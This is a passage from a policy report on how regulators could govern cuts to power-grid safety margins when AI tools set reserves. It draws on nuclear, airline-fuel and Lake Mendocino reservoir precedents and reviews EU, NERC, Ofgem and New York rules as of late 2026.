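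Averages from single routes can hide problems that affect many flights at once. On 26 July 2012, thunderstorms at Madrid forced many aircraft to divert. Three Ryanair flights, all with legal plans, needed Valencia as their alternate airport at the same time and declared fuel emergencies on the way there. All landed safely. The Irish Aviation Authority found that each had left with more fuel than its flight plan required, but it recommended that the airline review its fuel policy.

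### Storing water in flood space at Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, stores water and protects towns downstream from floods. Its dam belongs to the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose operating manual dates from 1959. In winter the manual reserved everything above 68,400 acre-feet for floodwater (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters). That left roughly 48,000 acre-feet empty, and operators had to release any water that entered this space even if no storm was coming. They released water after a storm in December 2012, and the following year was extremely dry.

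Under forecast-informed reservoir operation, operators may keep some of that water while the forecast is dry. One version of the method uses 61 simulations of how much water could flow into the lake over the next 15 days. For each day, the program calculates the share of simulations in which the lake overfills and compares it with a limit that is higher for more distant days. Suppose the limit is 20% at ten days and 5% at three. If six of the 61 simulations (10%) show the lake overfilling in ten days' time, operators keep the water. If six still show it overfilling when the storm is three days away, they release enough to reduce that number to three.

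Engineers led by Sonoma Water, the local supplier, tested this method on past forecasts for 1985 to 2010. In these tests, it raised the lake's median storage at the end of September by about a third, without markedly changing how often floods occurred downstream. The Corps then allowed a more limited version as a temporary deviation from the manual, letting operators fill up to 11,650 acre-feet of the flood space, or about a quarter. In the winter of 2019–20, this left the lake with about 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more water than the old rules would have.

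The size of the encroachment matters because operators have to be able to release the extra water before a storm arrives. At 2,000 cubic feet a second, releasing 11,650 acre-feet takes about three days, so the forecast has to be reliable at least that far ahead. If the forecast fails completely, three-quarters of the flood space is still empty.

The local supplier and its scientific partners had to show that the method would save water without increasing flood risk. The Corps made the decision and kept control of releases. Operators record storage, releases and river flows, and scientists compare the forecasts with what happened. A deviation expires after a fixed period unless the Corps renews it, and the Corps can return to the old limit at any time by releasing the stored water. Writing the method into the manual makes it permanent, so the Corps undertook that revision only after trials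 under temporary permission.

The trials gave stronger evidence of the gain in stored water than of safety. The winter of 2019–20 was dry, which made the stored water valuable but hardly tested the flood protection. The Corps also belonged to the committee that studied the method, so the approval was not fully independent.

Forecasts also create disputes about blame. After the 2011 floods in Brisbane, Australia, a judge held the operators of Wivenhoe Dam negligent, partly because they had relied on rain that had already fallen instead of forecasts. An appeal court cleared the dam's owner in 2021. A manual that includes forecasts needs to specify which forecast operators must use and what they must do when that forecast changes.

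### Which features would work on a grid

| | Nuclear plants | Airline fuel | Lake Mendocino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proves what | Owner: the added risk is small, and margins and layers of protection remain | Airline: the new scheme is as safe as the old one | Water supplier and scientists: more water, no added flood risk |
| Limit on the cut | Risk thresholds and the other tests | Five-minute minimum; final reserve untouched | About a quarter of the flood space |
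| What is measured afterward | Equipment performance | Fuel overruns, diversions, low-fuel landings | Storage, river flows, forecast errors |
| How permission ends | NRC order, often after a cost justification | Authority amends or revokes the scheme | Deviation expires, or the Corps returns to the old limit |
| Way out in an emergency | Shut down the reactor | Land elsewhere | Release water early |
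| Main weakness | Small changes accumulate; models miss some failures | Many flights may need the same alternate | Few severe storms in the trials |

The nuclear rule on calculation methods would apply to power grids almost unchanged. A grid operator can lower its reserve by replacing the model that calculates it, without changing any equipment, just as a plant owner can gain apparent margin from new software. Cumulative accounting would also apply if the regulator measured every cut from a fixed starting point instead of from last year's level.

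The Lake Mendocino example suggests how to size a cut in grid reserves. If a wind forecast gives six hours' reliable warning and idle plants could supply 400 MW within that time, an operator could safely hold up to 400 MW less reserve for wind forecast errors, provided those plants were not already counted elsewhere. This reasoning does not apply to reserves held for the sudden failure of a power station, which comes without warning.

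Permissions with expiry dates would also work, but only if the old margin still exists when the permission ends. An airline can buy more fuel the same day, but a grid operator can't buy reserve from a plant that closed two years earlier. Britain's staged inertia cut has the same weakness. The permission would therefore have to include keeping the old capacity available.

An aircraft that has used its contingency fuel can land somewhere else, though its passengers arrive late. A grid has to keep running, and when its reserve is gone, the operator's last resort is to disconnect customers, which is the harm the reserve was meant to prevent. European guidance allows 90% coverage only because a crew has other places to land and still has its final reserve. A grid operator therefore can't cite airline practice to justify similar coverage unless it has another layer of protection behind the reserve.

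A flight that runs low on fuel usually endangers only itself, whereas a shortage of reserve affects everyone on the grid. An airline can also learn from hundreds of flights a year on one route, while a grid may go decades without the event that a margin is meant to cover. Airline methods therefore suit the reserve for everyday forecast errors, but the nuclear procedure is the closer model for rare events because it requires layers of protection that don't depend on the risk estimate being right.

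## Rules, incentives and monitoring for grids that use AI

The owner of a nuclear plant must follow a written procedure before relying on a smaller margin. Grid operators have similar procedures for only a few margins, such as Britain's minimum inertia, and can often shrink the others by changing a setting or a model. Regulators can require them for more margins, but every rule costs customers something, and an operator can usually find a way around a badly written one.

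Suppose an operator holds 2,000 MW of reserve at $5 per MW per hour, and an AI tool has just replaced the fixed table that set how much to hold.

### Floors and fixed baselines

A floor is a minimum reserve that the operator may propose to lower but cannot lower on its own. If the regulator sets the floor at 1,700 MW, and the AI tool would have chosen 1,500 MW on 200 calm days a year, the floor costs customers $4.8 million a year (200 MW × $5 per MW per hour × 4,800 hours). The operator should publish this cost every year so that the regulator can see which floors are expensive enough to review.

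The floor should apply to the reserve that the operator schedules in advance. If it also applied during an emergency, staff might hesitate to use the reserve just after a power station fails, which is when customers need it. The rule can instead set a deadline for restoring what they use.

The easiest way to evade a reserve floor is to count reserve that is too slow or already promised elsewhere. The floor should therefore specify what must be delivered, for example 1,700 MW within ten minutes, sustained for at least an hour, from locations where congested lines won't block it. The regulator can test a sample of providers without warning.

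A minimum reserve level doesn't prevent a series of small cuts above it. Suppose the rules let the operator cut any margin by up to 5% a year without approval. An operator that cuts 3% every year stays within that limit, but after eight years a 2,000 MW reserve is down to 1,567 MW, a 22% reduction. If the limit applied to the total cut since a fixed starting date, the operator would need approval for its second cut, which brings the total to 5.9%.

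A fixed baseline goes out of date as the grid changes. If a developer connects a power station larger than any before it, the same 2,000 MW of reserve protects the grid less than before. The baseline should therefore record the event the reserve covered and the coverage it achieved, as well as the megawatts. Keeping the reserve constant while the largest possible loss grows would then count as a cut.

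An operator can get around a baseline by asking for a new one whenever it changes its method, or by spreading cuts across several margins. It might cut 4% from the reserve, 4% from voltage control and 4% from the spare capacity on lines. Each cut is below 5%, but all three margins may protect the same city in the same storm. The regulator can require figures under both the old and new methods for two years after any reset, and use the margin register to add up all cuts that affect the same event.

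### Approval when software changes a margin

Most changes to an AI tool look like maintenance, and a regulator can't review every retraining, so it is more practical to require approval based on how a change affects reserves. Before a new version takes over, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same past days, including the worst storms. If the new version holds at least as much reserve, the operator logs the change and goes ahead. If reserves drop by more than 1% on average, or 3% on any storm day, the operator has to wait for approval.

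If the new version would save 300 MW of reserves, a 60-day review costs about $2.2 million. Reserve increases should take effect immediately, since a delay could leave the grid short.

A developer who knows the test days can tune the model to pass, so the regulator should keep some of them secret and replace them every year. An operator can also keep the same model but change its inputs or settings, such as the weather data, the risk target, or the penalty the software assigns to a shortage. A supplier may do the same through an automatic update. The rule has to cover all these changes, as well as recommendations that staff normally accept.

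### Splitting a forecasting gain

In the earlier example, reducing the standard deviation of forecast errors from 1,000 to 800 MW let the operator cut its reserve from 2,000 to 1,600 MW while shortfalls stayed at 399 half-hours a year. A regulator might allow only half of that cut, to 1,800 MW. At $5 per megawatt per hour, keeping the other 200 MW costs $8.8 million a year.

That money insures customers against an exaggerated claim. If the true standard deviation turns out to be 900 MW, only half of the promised improvement is real. A reserve of 1,600 MW would then fall short in about 660 half-hours a year, while 1,800 MW would keep the number at 399. With reserves sized this way, customers are no worse off as long as the share of the promised improvement that the operator uses to cut reserves is no larger than the share that is real.

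A regulator can therefore start with a small share for savings and raise it as evidence comes in. Half is an arbitrary share. If the old reserve missed its target, the whole gain should go to safety until the operator meets that target. If the old reserve was far larger than the target required, most of the gain can go to savings.

An operator can inflate the gain from a new model by comparing it with a poor version of the old one. The comparison should use the forecast the operator was using on the baseline date.

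### Expiry dates and independent review

A regulator can permit a lower margin until a set date, after which the margin returns to its old level unless the regulator renews the permission. When Ofgem suspended the 2026 review of frequency risk, the policy already in force continued. Under an expiry rule, a missed review would instead raise the margin, giving whoever wants the cut a reason to get the review done.

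The main costs are staff time and keeping the old capacity available. A two-year period might suit a reserve for everyday forecast errors, because it would capture a useful number of shortfalls. No practical period is long enough for rare events, so renewal should depend on results from tests and milder disturbances, never on quiet years alone.

An expiry date on permission to cut reserves can fail if regulators renew the permission out of habit or if operators let the old capacity close. To guard against closures, the permission should end early if the capacity needed to reverse the cut falls below an agreed amount.

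Independent review is of little use unless the reviewer asks the right question. In the inertia case, a check of NESO's own process missed the serious gaps that Ofgem's reviewer later found. Operators can also weaken a review by withholding code or data as confidential. The regulator should therefore write the questions, give the reviewer the code and raw data under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the findings.

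Most of the cost of reviewing a proposed reserve cut comes from delay. If a £300,000 review takes two months and the cut would save £20 million a year, customers and the operator lose £3.3 million in savings, eleven times the reviewer's fee. Starting the review early therefore saves far more than hiring a cheaper reviewer.

### How a harmful cut can still pay

Many regulators use price controls, which fix what a network company may charge for several years and let it keep part of any savings. Suppose cutting a safety margin saves £20 million a year and the company keeps half. The cut exposes customers to a blackout that costs £2 billion and happens once in 50 years on average, an expected loss of £40 million a year.

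| Per year | Operator | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | +£10 million | +£10 million | +£20 million |
| Expected loss | None | −£40 million | −£40 million |
| Net result | +£10 million | −£30 million | −£20 million |

The operator gains from a decision that leaves society as a whole £20 million a year worse off. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. There is a 90% chance of five years without the blackout, so the managers who made the cut will probably have moved on with a good record before anything goes wrong.

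The operator's interests would match everyone else's if it paid the same share of the loss as it keeps of the saving. Half of the loss is £1 billion, or £20 million a year on average, and an operator that had to pay that would refuse the cut. But few network companies could pay £1 billion. If the law caps the penalty at £100 million, the expected cost is only £2 million a year, and the cut still earns the operator £8 million a year. Fines work even less well on NESO, which is publicly owned, because customers or taxpayers would pay them.

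A regulator could instead charge the operator £20 million for each year it holds the lower margin, without waiting for a blackout. But the charge depends on the estimated probability of a blackout. If one would really happen once in 200 years, the expected loss is £10 million a year and the cut is worth making. The break-even point is once in 100 years, and it would take many decades of operation to find out whether blackouts are more or less frequent than that. Financial incentives therefore can't replace a floor on the margin when the events are this rare.

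They are much more useful for everyday forecast errors, because shortfalls happen often enough for the regulator to count them. The regulator can let the operator keep a share of any saving made while measured coverage stays the same or improves, and none of a saving that comes from accepting more risk. Giving the operator no share at all would also remove the temptation to take more risk, but would leave it little reason to look for waste.

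### Penalties and executive pay

Penalties work best when they apply to something the regulator can measure every month, such as reserve that providers sold but failed to deliver, or the voltage-control targets that Spanish plants missed without penalty. Regulators should fine operators heavily for concealing near misses but not for reporting them, because an operator fined for every near miss it reports would soon report fewer.

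Bonuses that reward only savings can undo a well-designed price control. Deferring a bonus for five years hardly helps, because a once-in-50-years event has only about a 10% chance of happening in time to cancel it. It would be better to tie the bonus to yearly results, such as measured coverage and performance in surprise tests of reserve providers and in drills where staff run the grid without the AI tool.

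New York is auditing management pay at 13 major utilities. Earlier audits found that several companies, including Con Edison, should focus pay more on ratepayers, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Approval Of First-Of-Its-Kind Plan To Audit Utility Company Salaries*. Ratepayers want lower bills, among other things, so even a bonus tied to their interests could reward a thinner safety margin unless it also counted reliability. In Britain, Ofgem consulted in December 2025 on new requirements for performance-related pay at NESO, clearer minimum standards and the Independent Challenge Panel. Scottish Renewables' *SR Response* gives April 2026 as the planned start.

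### Operators that bear the blame but not the cost

An operator may also hold too much reserve. Suppose its managers would lose their jobs after a blackout, while customers pay the whole cost of preventing one. Another 500 MW of reserve, at £5 per megawatt an hour, would cost customers £22 million a year. If it lowers the chance of a £2 billion blackout from 1 in 200 a year to 1 in 250, it is worth only £2 million a year. The managers would still have good reason to buy it, because it makes them less likely to lose their jobs.

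Potomac Economics made a similar complaint about Texas after 2021. Cutting the operator's incentive payment, as the CNMC did in Spain, discourages necessary protection as well as waste. A more precise rule would let the operator raise any margin immediately after an incident. The increase would end after a year unless the operator justified it with evidence as good as a regulator would expect for a cut.

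### Signals that a margin is getting thin

A margin can shrink even when everyone follows the rules, because demand grows and plants close. New York's system operator, NYISO, describes this in *Emergency Tools to Stabilize Grid Are Becoming More Common* (2025). It asked large customers to reduce their demand 22 times during the 2025 peak seasons, after years of rarely or never doing so. It also expects to use emergency procedures, such as lowering the voltage or importing emergency power, for roughly three times as many hours in 2034 as in 2026.

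NYISO's planning models already count on those procedures to close gaps in supply. An operator that needs them on an ordinary bad day has fewer left for a worse one, and customers who are called on too often may drop out. NYISO attributes this trend mainly to plant closures, rising demand and limits on winter fuel, and AI has nothing to do with it. But a reserve cut that was safe in 2026 may be unsafe in 2034, and counts like these would give a warning.

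The thresholds in the table are illustrations. A regulator would set them from the grid's own history before approving a cut.

| Signal | Operator investigates | Operator restores the previous margin | Regulator suspends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours within 5% of a limit, compared with the baseline for that season | 25% more in a month | 50% more over a quarter | Twice as many for two quarters |
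| Times the reserve ran out, if three a quarter are expected | Five in a quarter | Seven in a quarter | Seven in each of two quarters |
| Emergency procedures beyond those in the plan | Any | Two in a year | Three in a year |
| Near misses | Any | One that the margin should have covered | One that the operator failed to report |
| Staff overriding the tool to add protection | Twice the usual rate | Four times the usual rate for a month | The operator can't explain the rise |
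| Changes to the model that lower the margin | Any | One that skipped the test on past days | A second within a year |

A threshold has to be high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If the reserve runs out at random, three times a quarter on average, it will run out five or more times in a quarter by chance about once every 16 months. A threshold of five is therefore acceptable for starting an investigation but too low for changing the margin. The reserve will run out seven or more times in a quarter by chance only about once in seven and a half years. If the true rate doubles, there is an 86% chance that at least one quarter within a year will reach seven.

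Overrides are harder to interpret, because a fall in their rate may mean either that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. The simulator tests described earlier can help show which. The direction of overrides also matters, since experienced staff who keep adding reserve to what the tool recommends may know about a risk that is missing from its data.

Operators should report all the counts together, because they can keep one low by raising another, for example by buying emergency imports just before the reserve runs out. The counts also need careful definitions, because a scale that ignores short events can miss the worst ones, as one did in Spain.

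The engineer on shift should be able to raise a margin at any hour without asking anyone. Lowering it again should require approval from the operator's chief engineer, and going below the floor should require approval from the regulator. When a count reaches the level for restoring the margin, the operator should restore it without waiting for a meeting. PJM's rule is an example of a slow trigger, because it waits for three failed auctions before a special purchase.

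### Records of what the tool did

To enforce these rules, a regulator must be able to find out what the tool did on a particular day. For each recommendation, the operator should store the version of the model, the inputs and their times, the recommended amount, any floor that raised it, and what staff did with it. The operator can later add the amount the grid turned out to need. A tool that runs every five minutes produces about 105,000 records a year, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive at one megabyte each.

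Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) similarly recommends keeping an auditable record of how a system produced its outputs and how people used them. It adds that companies should not rely on a recommendation that nobody can explain or challenge when making a major investment. Setting a reserve level once is a much smaller decision, but setting reserves slightly too low for a year can put customers at just as much risk.

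A regulator can test the records by picking ten half-hours at random and asking the operator to reproduce the AI's recommendations for each. Few utilities would pass this test today, if the expert Wilden quotes is right. The operator should also send the regulator a copy of each day's records that same day, so that nobody can alter them after a blackout.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing the supply of electricity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The EU published that regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date for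 critical infrastructure as 2 December 2027.

Many grid tools may never come under these duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines require a safety component to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system that only improves efficiency or cost does not qualify. The government must also have designated the organization using the component as a critical entity. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030.

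The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* also place demand forecasting outside the high-risk class, along with forecasts of grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a fault in an imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but considers the link to harm too indirect. A model that sets reserves would probably fall outside the class for the same reason, especially if the operator describes its purpose as saving money.

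The boundary isn't clear, however. The same page classes software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on grid stability, but not when a person checks the anomalies to improve a decision. Many control rooms could describe the same tool either way. The guidelines were still a draft in early September, and the Commission says it may update the examples.

In North America, NERC's mandatory standards apply whatever software an operator uses, and NERC does not appear to have one specifically for AI. Its standard BAL-002 requires operators to prepare enough reserve to cover their most severe single loss. An operator whose largest loss is 1,200 MW could therefore cut its contingency reserve from 1,500 to 1,200 MW and still comply. NERC's cybersecurity standards require many owners to authorize and record software changes, but those records are meant to protect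 control systems from intruders and need not mention reserves. CSIS has recommended that NIST, the US standards institute, work with FERC and the Department of Energy on shared standards for validating grid AI. These standards would build on a voluntary NIST framework.

Britain relies on guidance, which sets out good practice but adds no new obligations. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), published in May, recommends change control, records that explain the basis of AI decisions, and monitoring for drift. It also warns about lost skills and the overreporting of positive outcomes, both of which matter when an operator wants to keep a saving. The trade association Energy UK (2025) found an earlier draft too prescriptive and asked Ofgem to replace "should be" with "could be" in places.

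Ofgem comes closest to requiring disclosure in a sentence about AI in grid management, which refers to a "duty to be transparent about adjustments that are made". The sentence appears in a passage on pricing and trading, and it doesn't specify which adjustments count, how large they must be, or whom the company must tell. A regulator would struggle to use it against an operator that had reduced its reserve without disclosing it.

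In *AI assurance* (June 2026), Ofgem asked for views on how companies should demonstrate that AI works safely in areas such as system balancing. It listed decision logs, independent audits and incident reports as possible methods, and noted that the industry has limited ways to monitor AI performance in real time. Ofgem proposed no new requirements, but it may add detail later.

The British government is encouraging wider use of AI. *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* argues that AI can use assets more efficiently, so the country needs to build less. Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review published in September 2026, recommends moving to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning", with clear governance as AI systems become more autonomous. Risk-based operation makes minimum safety margins more important, because without them an operator could reduce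 protection by lowering its estimate of risk. The government plans to publish a strategy for AI in energy in 2027, according to *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for Clean Energy Vision*, so it could still include a rule that sets these minimums.

New York's order of 17 September goes furthest in requiring utilities to disclose the AI they use. Utility Dive reported that, besides the inventory, utilities must disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the Public Service Commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will report twice a year and state what type of model they use. The order is addressed to utilities, but NYISO, which FERC regulates, runs the state's reserve markets.

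| | Status | Does it cover a model that sets reserves? | Must the operator disclose a cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Probably not | No |
| NERC standards | Mandatory | Yes, but only through the reserve it produces | No, if the operator still meets the minimum |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Good practice | Yes | No specific duty |
| New York's order | Mandatory | Yes, if a utility uses it | It must list the tool, but not the cut |

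So none of the four clearly requires an operator to disclose that AI has reduced a margin. Where operators must disclose cuts, the duty comes from older grid rules, such as the one that required NESO to seek approval for lower inertia, and applies only to the margins those rules specify.

New York could, at little cost, add columns to its inventory for which margin the tool affects, the margin's size before and after, and the event it covers. Elsewhere, a regulator could require notice before any change in software, data or settings lowers a registered margin by more than 1% from its baseline. The notice would include the test on past days and the split between safety and savings.

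### The objection that these rules protect waste

All these rules favor existing margins, some of which remain only because nobody has questioned them. Utilities that earn a return on what they build would welcome a rule that makes idle equipment hard to remove. Delay is also expensive, as Ofgem's refusal of the first inertia request showed.

Strict rules can discourage caution. An operator that can raise a margin in a minute but needs a year to lower it may decide not to raise it for a passing storm. Margins that can only go up also accumulate over time without anyone checking whether they still work.

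Much of this is a fair criticism of badly designed rules, and most of it can be fixed. Temporary increases should expire automatically and leave the baseline unchanged. The regulator should also have deadlines and publish what each month of delay costs. If a thorough search finds no event that a margin covers, the operator should be able to remove the margin after 30 days' notice instead of a full review.

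Scrutiny should also depend on how easily the operator can reverse the cut. Cuts to the reserve it buys each day for forecast errors may need only notice and monthly figures, because it can buy more the next day. A cut that will lead owners to close power stations needs approval, because a later regulator can't undo it.

Some waste will remain even under good rules. In the example of the 1,700 MW floor, customers might pay $4.8 million a year for protection they don't need. But that cost appears in the accounts every year, where anyone can challenge it, while a floor set too low may go unnoticed until there is a blackout.
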